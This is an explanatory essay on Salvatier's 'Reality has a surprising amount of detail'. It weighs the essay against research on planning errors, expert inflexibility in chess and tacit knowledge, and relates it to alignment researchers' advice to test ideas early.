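# John Salvatier's "Reality has a surprising amount of detail" and early experiments in alignment research

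## The staircase argument: why simple plans fail

John Salvatier's *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* is a short essay about why plans go wrong and clever people get stuck. Salvatier, a software developer who spent much of his teens helping his father fix up buildings the family owned, put it on his website on 13 May 2017. He argues that almost every task, however simple it looks, contains many small facts, which he calls details, that decide whether a plan for it works. He also argues that people who have missed such details cannot easily tell, and that this is how even leading experts get stuck.

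Many of the essay's readers came from the community around LessWrong, a discussion website about reasoning better and the risks of advanced AI, and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both communities overlap with AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment researchers teach a similar rule about testing ideas early.

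By 2017 Salvatier had worked on statistics software and on forecasts about AI. *Probabilistic programming in Python using PyMC3* (Salvatier, Wiecki and Fonnesbeck, 2016) presented a package that lets users write a statistical model as Python code and then estimates the model's unknowns automatically. The paper lists his affiliation as AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how AI might develop. He also co-wrote *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017), a survey of AI researchers' forecasts that came out in the same month as the essay. The essay itself doesn't discuss AI, and most of its examples come from carpentry and kitchen physics.

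### Building the stairs

The basic plan for a flight of basement stairs is simple. Two long boards, which stores sell as 2 inches by 12 inches by 16 feet, run side by side from the main floor to the basement. Shorter boards lie across them as steps, and an angle bracket on each side supports each step. Salvatier first divides the work into tasks: cut both ends of the long boards at the correct angle, screw brackets to the main floor, screw the long boards into those brackets, attach the angle brackets, and screw down the steps.

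Even the first cut requires something the plan leaves out. The board has no obvious line to cut along, so the builder must either find a trick for tracing the angle or calculate it. The builder also has to choose a slope, and one that looks reasonable when they cut it can feel unsafe to walk on. The cut has to be quite straight too, so the builder needs to attach a guide for the saw to run along.

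Next, the builder draws lines to mark where each step will sit. The lines must all be at the same angle to the board, so the builder needs a tool that repeats an angle reliably. Drawing them may reveal that the board itself is not straight, because mills cut lumber while it is wet and it warps as it dries. The builder goes back to the store for straighter boards, redraws the lines, and screws on the angle brackets exactly where they should go, but the brackets still end up crooked. A screw that enters at a slight slant turns its bracket and then clamps it in that position. Drilling a guide hole first prevents this, but a crooked bracket that is already attached has to be moved about an inch, because a screw tends to slide back into its old hole.

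For the steps, Salvatier warns that screws longer than 2 inches will come up through the wood and into somebody's foot. But a 2-inch screw may come through as well. Salvatier does not give the thickness of the steps, though if they are also "two-inch" lumber, they are really about an inch and a half thick, because North American mills name boards by their size before drying and planing.

Any carpenter knows these things. But a person can hold the whole plan in mind, correctly, and know none of them.

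The following example, which is not from the essay, shows how omitting one fact can produce a bad fit. Suppose the stairs must drop 8 feet over a horizontal run of 10 feet. The slope is then the angle whose tangent is 8/10, about 38.7°, and the board must span √(8² + 10²) ≈ 12.8 feet, so a 16-foot board is long enough. At the top, the board meets a vertical face. A "12-inch" board is really about 11¼ inches wide, so a vertical cut across it at this slope is 11.25 / cos 38.7° ≈ 14.4 inches long. These calculations assume a straight board. If the board curves slightly, so that its end points 1° away from the assumed line, a cut made at the calculated angle to the board's edge will be 1° off vertical. Over 14.4 inches, this opens a gap of 14.4 × tan 1°, or about a quarter of an inch.

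A builder can avoid the gap by holding the board in place and tracing the cut onto it, since the pencil line already allows for the curve. This is why Salvatier thinks tracing is more accurate than calculating here. The builder could also measure the warp and correct the calculated angle by 1°, but would only think to do so if they already knew that boards warp, which the trigonometry doesn't include.

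Salvatier grants that these particular details belong to stair carpentry, but he thinks nearly everything else has details of its own, and that newcomers will mistake them for a personal failing. Programmers, for instance, tend to think their trade is unusually fiddly, but he thinks they just do new things more often than other people. In a small case from his own work, *Probabilistic programming in Python using PyMC3* needed two corrections to its example code after publication. One was needed because an import line, which loads the functions a program uses, pointed to the wrong part of the package for the exponential function.

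### Boiling water

Salvatier finds surprising detail in physics as well as in carpentry. His example is the boiling point of water, commonly given as 100 °C. As a pot heats, small bubbles gather while the water is still cool enough to touch, then there is a hiss and patches of bubbles rise, and then larger bubbles break the surface. Someone watching has to decide which of these stages counts as boiling. He adds that water boils at a higher temperature in a glass pot than in a metal one, and higher still if the glass has been cleaned with sulphuric acid.

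Historical sources support nearly all of his account. Chang's *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007) describes a 1750s thermometer with two boiling points, one near 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". So much uncertainty remained in 1776 that the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to recommend fixed points for thermometers. One of its members, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc, had earlier spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. This airless water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled off explosively. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that in De Luc's first trials, the oil bath around the water had to get as hot as 140 °C before continuous boiling seemed to begin, though he could not be sure that the water itself was that hot. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis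 Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2 °C in glass and 100 °C in metal, and in 1842 François Marcet heated water past 105 °C in acid-treated glass.

Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, went into a London laboratory to check whether these old reports were mistaken. The boiling temperature varied by about 3 °C with the vessel, and was lowest in metal and highest in some ceramics. Water from which he had removed the air did nothing visible for a long while and then burst at 108 to 109 °C. Salvatier writes that a drop of water between two other liquids can reach at least 300 °C with nothing happening. That figure is doubtful, because the highest nineteenth-century value Chang could trace is an estimated 200 °C, which Georg Krebs achieved in 1869. Salvatier's argument would still hold at the lower temperature.

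Chang says hardly anyone notices this variation because most people still boil water in the type of conditions that prevailed in nineteenth-century Europe. Which facts count as details depends on what a person is trying to do. The variation makes no difference to a cook, so by Salvatier's standard it is hardly a detail. But it is decisive for someone marking the 100° line on a thermometer, and it also matters to chemists, who drop "boiling chips" into their flasks so that the liquid boils smoothly instead of overheating.

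### Do harder missions have more details?

Salvatier accepts that dealing with details as they turn up is often enough for simple things that people have done for a long time. He thinks this fails for things that nobody knows to be possible, because harder projects have more details that are critical to success. One of his examples is a reusable rocket. It weighs far less when nearly empty than when full, so it cannot hover unless its engine can throttle down to a very small fraction of its original thrust. A rocket that cannot hover must reach zero speed exactly when it reaches the ground, and the engineers have to plan the whole trajectory around that.

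Salvatier supports this claim with examples but no measurements. The claim is also partly true by definition, since having many things to get right is part of what people mean by difficulty. Simple arithmetic does support it. Suppose, for illustration, that a newcomer handles each critical detail correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, and that a single mistake makes the plan fail. The plan then works about 82% of the time with ten details (0.98¹⁰) and about 13% of the time with a hundred.

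But that argument depends heavily on the assumption that one missed detail is fatal. A builder who makes a mistake with the stairs can go back to the lumber store and try again, while a rocket has only one chance to land. So the consequences of finding a detail late may separate hard missions from easy ones at least as much as the number of details does.

### Do people know what their plans leave out?

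Every plan leaves things out. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that even scientific explanations are always incomplete, because the world is infinitely complex. A plan that listed everything would be of no use to a builder anyway. The narrower claim worth testing is that people leave out more than they realise, and that these omissions cause them problems.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested the first half of this at Yale in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, participants rated on a 7-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell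 once they had tried to explain, an effect Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. The experiment had only 16 students, according to the encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*, but others have since found the same effect with many more people. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

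It is less clear how far this applies to stairs. Rozenblit and Keil found more overestimation for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and building stairs is a procedure. But people who rate themselves on pasta have usually cooked it, while a first-time builder has only walked on stairs. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. In the experiments of *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, people who explained one thing also lowered their ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

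The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. In the classic study, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students near the end of an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the records stopped had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. When students were told to assume that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could, their average prediction rose only to 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case dates. Students who expected to take longer did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), but their predictions were too short. In a second study, on everyday tasks, students were on average 74% certain of finishing their academic projects by the time they named, but did so in only 37% of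 cases.

The third study comes closest to Salvatier's point. Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about the plan and its likely progress, and 3% were about possible obstacles. But the researchers found no relation between what students mentioned and how accurate their predictions were. So there is good evidence that people leave obstacles out when they plan, but much weaker evidence that this makes them late.

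If missing parts were the only problem, listing the parts should help. In 2004, the psychologists Kruger and Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Some answered straight away, while others first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for. The people who made the list gave longer estimates. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes and extends this work.

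Hadjichristidis and colleagues then found that listing a task's parts can raise or lower an estimate of how long it will take. They gave 152 students a plain text and a formatted version and asked how long the formatting would take. Students whose question mentioned italics and boldface gave shorter estimates than students whose question named no parts, and those whose question mentioned special phonetic characters gave the longest. In another experiment, people getting ready for an imaginary date allowed more time after a reminder about taking off their jogging clothes, which comes first, than after one about putting on their chosen outfit, which comes last. The researchers argue that naming an unusual part focuses attention on it, so the estimate depends heavily on which part is named. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers break down a to-do list and found no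 reduction in the fallacy.

More detail can even make a forecast worse. The LessWrong post *Planning Fallacy* describes another Christmas-shopping experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, in which one group said where, when and how they would shop. This group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A group asked only when they would finish said four days before, and both groups finished about three days before. Listing recipients seems to make the job look bigger, while a detailed plan makes it look settled, and neither is likely to reveal an obstacle that nobody thought of.

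In the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues, having students connect their past experiences with the prediction at hand removed the bias. This is good advice for making a schedule. A first-time builder who asks how long stairs took other beginners will set aside the whole weekend, but still won't know to drill guide holes.

### Rao's objection

The writer Venkatesh Rao admires the essay but asks the opposite question in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, from early 2024. He points to a video of a stormy sea beside a rocky coast, generated by a program short enough to fit in a 280-character tweet. The program draws the scene by layering simple waves at smaller and smaller scales. Rao asks how much information the scene really holds if so little code can produce it. He answers the question in his title with "No, but it's kinda complicated," and admits that the character count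 leaves out the library code the program uses.

The objection does count against one reading of Salvatier. If detail meant how much there is to see when one looks closely, a tweet could supply plenty of it. But Salvatier doesn't object to short rules. He says that physical laws tend to be simple and that their consequences are often complex and counterintuitive.

The rule "wood warps as it dries" is far shorter than Rao's program and covers every bent board in the store, but a builder still has to look along the boards to see which have bent, how far, and whether the bend will spoil a particular cut. Similarly, Rao's program draws a sea but no particular harbour, and a skipper coming into port needs to know where the rocks are in that port. Even someone who had both the rule and the exact starting conditions would still have to work out the consequences and find the few that matter for the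 job.

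## Why experts stop noticing details

Experience should help people find the few facts that matter, but Salvatier's second argument is that it also makes even the best people in a field miss details.

Salvatier argues that people cannot direct their attention to a detail they have never noticed, because they don't know what to look for. Once they notice it, it soon becomes so much a part of how they see the task that they stop being aware of it. He calls a person's way of seeing a problem a frame, and he thinks it consists of the details that seem important to that person. People therefore don't see the details missing from their frame, and the details in it feel like common sense, so they find it hard to imagine that anything important could be missing.

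### Salvatier's cases

Salvatier once built a set of garage stairs with his brother and father, and they had to work out where to cut the long boards. After struggling with a heavy 16-foot board, Salvatier wanted to fetch his trigonometry textbook and calculate the angle, but his father insisted on tracing it. They stayed annoyed with each other for three hours. Looking back, Salvatier thinks he had seen the basic difficulty of the job, which his father had missed, but had not appreciated, as his father did, that diagrams and calculations leave out the shape of the wood. He now thinks drawing a diagram was probably a good idea but calculating the angle probably wasn't.

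The essay doesn't state the basic difficulty, which is probably that an uncut board is too long to lie where the finished one will go, so the builder cannot hold it in place and mark the cut. In the comments on Salvatier's essay, a maths teacher with no carpentry experience suggested standing a short, square-ended offcut on the floor beside the sloping board, drawing along its top to get a level line, and copying that line to where the cut should go. Another reader had been stuck on a shed ramp for a year.

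Each man in the quarrel could have learned the missing detail by asking the other, but people using early thermometers had nobody to ask. Many of these thermometers contained brandy or other spirits, and physicists even considered spirit as a standard fluid. Salvatier credits De Luc, who also shook the air out of water, with discovering that alcohol thermometers are highly nonlinear and vary a lot with the strength of the spirit, which is itself hard to measure. People could easily miss this because a thermometer marked at two known temperatures, with equal degrees between them, reads correctly at both marks even if the liquid expands unevenly. The errors lie between the marks, and someone whose two thermometers disagree on a mild day can blame poor workmanship.

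Salvatier also applies the argument to beliefs. If someone asks a climate scientist, or a person who rejects climate science, what would convince them they were wrong, he expects an extreme answer, such as learning that their side had faked all its data. He thinks it is much more likely that their side's data contains important mistakes that their colleagues don't want to discuss, and that they will miss these mistakes unless they pay close attention.

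He gives no evidence for this, and the two answers respond to different questions. Faked data would convince someone, while the mistakes would only make them start to doubt. A person who has a lot of good evidence should also need a lot to change their mind. People who have built a lot on a belief may also demand proof in proportion to what they would lose, as one commenter on Salvatier's essay suggested. They might see the awkward detail and refuse to give it any weight.

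### Chess players and the familiar move

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After practising one method, 64% of people failed a later puzzle that needed a simpler method, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised it.

Luchins's subjects were not experts after a few puzzles. Chess allows a better test because ratings measure players' skill precisely. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest. One was the smothered mate, a famous sequence that sacrifices the queen and here took five moves. The other was less familiar but took only three. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something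 shorter.

The researchers moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the short one, and showed this second position to the players who had failed. They also showed it to 24 weaker players who had not seen the first position.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was impossible |
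|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Everyone who had missed the short mate found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible, so they knew enough to find it. When the familiar solution was available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. That is a drop of about three standard deviations, and a player that far below an opponent has almost no chance of winning.

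Eye tracking helps to explain the failures. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up with two new groups of candidate masters. Players whose position allowed both solutions said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The effect also lasted into a second position, where the familiar solution no longer worked. Players who had struggled with the first position took 78 seconds to solve the second, while equally skilled players who hadn't seen the first took 37.

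This is close to what Salvatier describes. The players who failed had searched for about as long as those who succeeded, and they believed their search was open-minded. Other experts also underestimated the problem. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 of them, who predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the short mate, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did.

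The results fit less well with Salvatier's claim about the best in the world, because the strongest players were the least affected. In a second experiment, with four other problems and 36 new players, grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility.

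Even so, the strongest players were sometimes affected too. With only six grandmasters, a true success rate of 61% would still produce six successes about one time in twenty. In one problem of the second experiment, the familiar move loses the game by force, and a quarter of the top group still missed the best move. A third experiment used 12 specialists in one line of play, who knew that a standard plan fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. The researchers put the bishop on that square but also moved a knight so the plan would work. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other players did. Most players mentioned the plan and rejected it, because they had learned the importance of the bishop's position so well that they gave too little weight to the knight's.

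The experimenters knew the answers to all these positions. In the second experiment, the top group saw the best move immediately about half the time, presumably because they knew the pattern. A scientist working on an unsolved problem may be missing something nobody has noticed, as physicists were before De Luc tested alcohol. The chess results are good evidence that skill helps people look beyond a familiar idea when they already know the alternative, but they don't show how often leading experts miss something new to everyone.

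### What experts leave out

Salvatier also claims that people lose sight of the details they have learned. Pamela Hinds tested a related idea in 1999. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, people in Hinds's study predicted how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would need to learn tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time.

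In the four experiments in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023), people studied trivia questions and repeatedly estimated how many novices would know the answers. Their estimates got worse as they learned, because they lost the cues they had used to judge which questions were hard. Knowing about this problem may not help much, since Pohl and Hell found in 1996 that explicit warnings did not reduce it.

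But forgetting how hard something was to learn is different from being stuck. Someone who uses voicemail without thinking still uses it correctly. The forgotten details matter when that person has to plan a beginner's work or write instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example of this among physicists.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed members of laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970, two years after secretly running its first one. At atmospheric pressure, electricity tends to arc through a gas instead of spreading evenly, so the designers used pulses too short for an arc to build up. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

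The journals contained good information on how to build the laser, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that everyone who worked from written articles alone failed. The only people who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. Builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge, on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance, which slows changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Builders who had visited a working laser knew to make a complicated metal framework that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

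This probably matters because, in basic circuit theory, the duration of such a discharge grows roughly with the square root of the circuit's inductance. Quadrupling the inductance makes the pulse about twice as long, which gives an arc more time to form. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they should be.

Collins calls this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. People use it but have not written it down, and often cannot state it. His study strongly supports Salvatier's view that capable specialists can miss a crucial detail that is right in front of them. The laser builders at least knew that they had failed, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. The chess players had found a checkmate that worked, so they had no similar sign that they had missed a better one.

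Collins also argues that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to state even in principle. The laser is weak evidence for that, because once somebody has identified the trouble with the lead, they can explain it in one sentence. But identifying it can take a long time. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes Russian measurements of how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating. Western laboratories could not reproduce them for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was finding a support that absorbed none of the crystal's energy. Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

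### Can people learn to notice more?

Salvatier's remedy is to look for details one would not normally notice. This could mean asking how a crew built a road, based on its seams, or noticing that a meeting at work would have achieved little without one point that one person raised. When somebody clever seems badly wrong, he suggests finding out which details seem important to them, and why.

That last suggestion would probably have ended the quarrel with his father, and visiting a working laser helped the physicists in a similar way. The general advice to look harder has less support. The candidate masters thought they were looking for alternatives, but removing the familiar solution is what helped them. A researcher could try to imitate this by supposing their favourite approach is impossible and asking what they would do instead, but the chess experiments did not test whether imagining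 this is enough.

Salvatier writes that he has mostly fixed the problem for himself. A reader asked whether thinking so might be a way of getting stuck again. The reply was that it was tough to say: the advice was about a way of thinking, not particular details, but ways of thinking have a lot of detail too. I think the reader had a good point, because by Salvatier's own argument, fixing the problem would feel much the same as no longer noticing it.

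Another reader found the essay important but was not sure what to do next. Someone who was evidently Salvatier replied, admitting that he had not been very specific and was still figuring out what to tell people, but hoped to have more to say in the coming months. Later commenters were sorry that the posts had not continued.

Logan Strohl, another LessWrong writer, has developed a much more specific practice called naturalism. LessWrong's *Naturalism* page states its central idea as "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation." Strohl's *The Territory*, which doesn't cite Salvatier, describes the territory as whatever is made of something other than one's own perceptions and interpretations. In an early exercise, Strohl took a small metal tool for opening a phone's SIM tray, placed it on a table, listed assumptions about it, and tested some of them. Strohl had assumed it would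 taste sharp and metallic, which was wrong.

Strohl's students spend about three months practising habits of observation and hear very little theory. A student who wants to study confusion taps their leg whenever they notice they are confused, and writes a few words about it in a log each day. They also predict what noticing confusion will be like and compare the prediction with what happens. Unlike Salvatier's advice, the programme gives people a definite thing to do and predictions that can fail. One reader who tried the tapping discovered that they had been mixing up not knowing something with having a prediction turn out wrong.

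A commenter on *The Territory* who works on AI alignment doubted that their best work came from direct observation. They thought it came mostly from using some parts of their existing picture of a problem to work out others, and compared this to Einstein's confidence in general relativity before there was much evidence for it. Strohl replied that someone doing mathematics is obviously in contact with the territory. That may be right, but if hard thinking also counts as observation, the advice to observe rules out much less than it seemed to.

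In July 2023, Strohl asked LessWrong readers, *Which rationality posts are begging for further practical development?* Strohl was asking about posts that have important practical implications but don't explain the skills well enough. One reader's list included Salvatier's essay.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether naturalism works. The case for it depends on Strohl's experience and on reports from students and readers, and Strohl concedes that giving students so little explanation at the start might be a mistake. A useful trial would compare people who spent three months on these exercises with people who spent the same hours practising their own trade, since the chess results suggest that people already notice more as they become more skilled in a field.

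## Testing ideas early in alignment research

Salvatier's advice and Strohl's exercises are both meant to make people notice more. Alignment researchers more often tell each other to run a test early, so that the result exposes whatever they failed to notice.

This rule fits Salvatier's essay well but seems to have developed independently. A reader who reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they often bring it up in conversation because they keep hearing proposals that ignore how much detail reality contains, and that some of their own proposals had failed for the same reason. They also called it a clear introduction to crucial considerations, the movement's term for facts that could overturn a judgement about what is worth doing. That stretches the essay a little, since forgetting the guide holes makes the stairs crooked, whereas a crucial consideration would be that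 the house doesn't need stairs.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, calls the research rule "touching reality" in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, posted on LessWrong in early January 2023. He lists six related works, and Salvatier's essay isn't among them. One of the six, Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), doesn't mention Salvatier either. Chan says his advice is not new and describes it as the prevailing wisdom among many people who work in machine learning.

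### What counts as touching reality

Chan was writing for newcomers. In the typical case he describes, someone reads a few papers their friends are excited about, forms an ambitious hypothesis, and spends months on a detailed plan. Then they discover that the components don't work nearly as well as they expected.

Touching reality means getting concrete feedback on an idea. This usually comes from an experiment that checks whether a belief is right, and less often from a formal theory precise enough to prove new, non-trivial theorems. Writing code is not enough, since a program can run perfectly without testing any of its author's beliefs. Chan borrows Michael Dennis's threshold for a theory, which is the point where its author can use it to find their own mistakes.

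Chan gives four reasons to test ideas early. A newcomer's ideas are probably bad, especially in a field with so much tacit knowledge, and tests show where the newcomer's understanding is wrong. Published ideas may be bad too, because results often depend on quirks of one setup. Even an honest paper can leave out an assumption or a coding trick that its algorithm needs, much as the laser builders' circuit diagram left out the position of the capacitor. These problems add up when someone combines several unfamiliar algorithms. Finally, a concrete example helps when two people wrongly believe they have understood each other.

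He also describes what stopped him from following the rule. In late 2016 and early 2017 he spent a month on neural networks with a tree-shaped structure, on the theory that language is tree-shaped. He had no other ideas in machine learning, so he kept tidying up the code instead of running experiments. The theory was wrong, and today's language models don't have this tree-shaped structure. Chan thinks he would have found out much sooner by training small models on toy tasks where trees ought to help.

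In another project, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Chan trusted authority too much. The plan was for an AI system to learn what people value by choosing which questions to ask. The system needed to know how uncertain it was, and Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of possible values for each connection instead of a single one, seemed like the right tool. Professors who seemed impressive had published results with them that seemed impressive too. After several months the project had produced nothing. A few months later, an engineer at the centre found that many of the algorithms for these networks, including the one Chan had used, often could not approximate toy probability distributions with only four dimensions. Chan doesn't think anyone wrote this result up.

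But he thinks the biggest obstacle is that experiments are tedious. He once put off a project for a month and a half because he dreaded the fiddly parts. He also abandoned a paper after a conference rejected it for lacking a study with human participants, though this was during the pandemic, when he was already feeling gloomy. A commenter on the post admitted to putting off experiments for days or weeks, then finishing them in one to three hours and getting really useful results.

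Chan often knew what he should test and avoided it. This is mostly a different problem from the one Salvatier describes, in which the builder can't see the missing detail. The Bayesian network example is closer to Salvatier's, because Chan and many of his colleagues didn't suspect the algorithm.

Chan's first tactic is to look for whatever could make the project fail and test it as soon as possible. He also recommends toy examples, the smallest cases that would show the idea is right. If a component is hard to build but isn't the main source of doubt, a researcher can use a stand-in. For instance, someone studying debate between language models could begin with human debaters, or write a good prompt for an existing model instead of training a new one. Working with good collaborators helped Chan most, since he finds it much easier to think of obvious tests for other people's ideas than for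 his own.

Scott Emmons, another machine learning researcher, replied that toy examples help make a concept clear, but that someone with an empirical idea, such as a better network design, should spend basically no time on them. Improvements on toy problems often disappear on real ones, and in his experience many papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, don't hold up for this reason. He advised keeping experiments simple without making them toys, for example by prompting a real language model instead of testing on a tiny or hard-coded one. Chan accepted the point and added a note to the post that results on toy examples are not enough.

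Chan's tree-shaped networks show why Emmons was right to worry. They might well have beaten other methods on toy tasks chosen to suit trees, which would have given Chan a reason to continue working on them. The four-dimensional distributions were a better test because any sound method should have handled such easy cases, so failure was evidence against the networks.

Chan also warns against the opposite mistake of trusting only results and never asking why something works, which leads to trying small variations blindly. He thinks this mistake is more common in universities and companies than on LessWrong. In his preface to *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, a collection of such posts, he tells readers not to take the advice too seriously, since some people need the opposite advice.

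### Which part to test first

Many projects have several parts that must all work. Steinhardt recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per unit of time. He used to do the easy parts first, and often reached the hard part only to find that it ruined the whole plan. The hardest part isn't always the best place to start, though, because a long, tricky calculation can be hard and still be almost certain to succeed.

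The numbers in this example are illustrative and not his. Part A takes 10 days and works with probability 0.9. Part B takes 2 days and works with probability 0.3. The researcher needs both parts to work and stops if either fails.

- Starting with A costs 10 days, plus 2 more in the 90% of cases where A works: 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 expected days.
- Starting with B costs 2 days, plus 10 more in the 30% of cases where B works: 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 expected days.

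The project succeeds 27% of the time in either order. Starting with B only makes failure cheaper.

Steinhardt's own formula assumes that a failure can show itself at any moment during the work, at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting through a part that takes time T without a failure is then e^(−λT). Setting this equal to the part's probability of success, p, gives

λ = ln(1/p) / T

and the part with the highest λ goes first. Here λ is about 0.01 per day for A and 0.60 per day for B.

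If failures show up only at the end of a part, the calculation changes slightly. Starting with A is then better when T_A + p_A·T_B is less than T_B + p_B·T_A, which rearranges to

(1 − p_A) / T_A > (1 − p_B) / T_B

so the researcher should rank parts by their chance of failure divided by their length. Steinhardt thought this version would become unmanageable with many parts, because one would have to compare every possible order. In fact the same ranking works for a list of any length, since swapping two neighbouring parts doesn't change the expected cost of the others.

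The two versions sometimes give different orders. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time, and a hard one takes 4 hours and works 40% of the time. The constant-rate formula puts the hard task first, while the other calculation favors starting with the easy one, though this saves only 6 minutes in about 4 hours.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. Steinhardt says he made up the ones he uses, and he sorts real tasks into rough groups. Salvatier's argument implies that guesses will also tend to be too high, because people can't allow for details they haven't noticed. Short tests give some protection. A researcher who wrongly thought B was 95% likely to work would still do it first, because it takes little time.

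Researchers can often learn whether a part will work before finishing it. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples and reading some of them before preparing a large dataset. He also builds early versions of a system with a component that cheats, for instance by using the correct answers. If the system still performs badly, replacing that component with one that doesn't cheat is unlikely to help. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before working this way and then finished a project every four months on average, though he had made other changes too.

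Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* quotes Steinhardt's principle and turns it into a sequence of steps for experiments on language models. The researcher first sends 10 to 100 messages to existing models in an ordinary chat window, then adds examples of good answers to the prompt, then generates many answers and keeps the best. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, comes after that, and reinforcement learning comes last because it is slow and needs complicated code. Perez also advises keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that the researcher can run one overnight and use its results to plan the next in the morning. He thinks testing ideas in the quickest way possible can yield at least ten times as much information per unit of time.

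### Can researchers judge an idea without testing it?

Early tests would matter less if experienced researchers could tell from a description whether an idea would work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang checked this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They had 43 researchers carry out ideas that other experts had already rated as written proposals. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, had written the other 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher received a random idea within a topic they had chosen and didn't know whether a person or the system had written it. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average, and could adjust the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, scored the finished papers and code.

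| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On every measure, the AI ideas had at first scored higher than the human ideas, but their scores then fell significantly more. They ended up lower than the human ideas' scores, though there were so few projects that this final difference could be due to chance.

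The average scores of human ideas barely changed on three of the four measures, but this doesn't show that experts judge human ideas well, because individual scores can rise and fall without changing the average. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score on paper was in most cases only weakly related to its later score. Disagreement among reviewers would also weaken that relation, so it isn't an exact measure of how well they predict.

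Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that a proposal would be a solid paper if the experiments worked, and that there might be no paper if they didn't. Reviewers of the finished work noticed missing comparisons with simpler methods, heavy computing requirements and poor performance outside the chosen task, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. One AI idea had excited reviewers partly because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers dropped the human study from six AI ideas in this way, but leaving those ideas out didn't change the main result.

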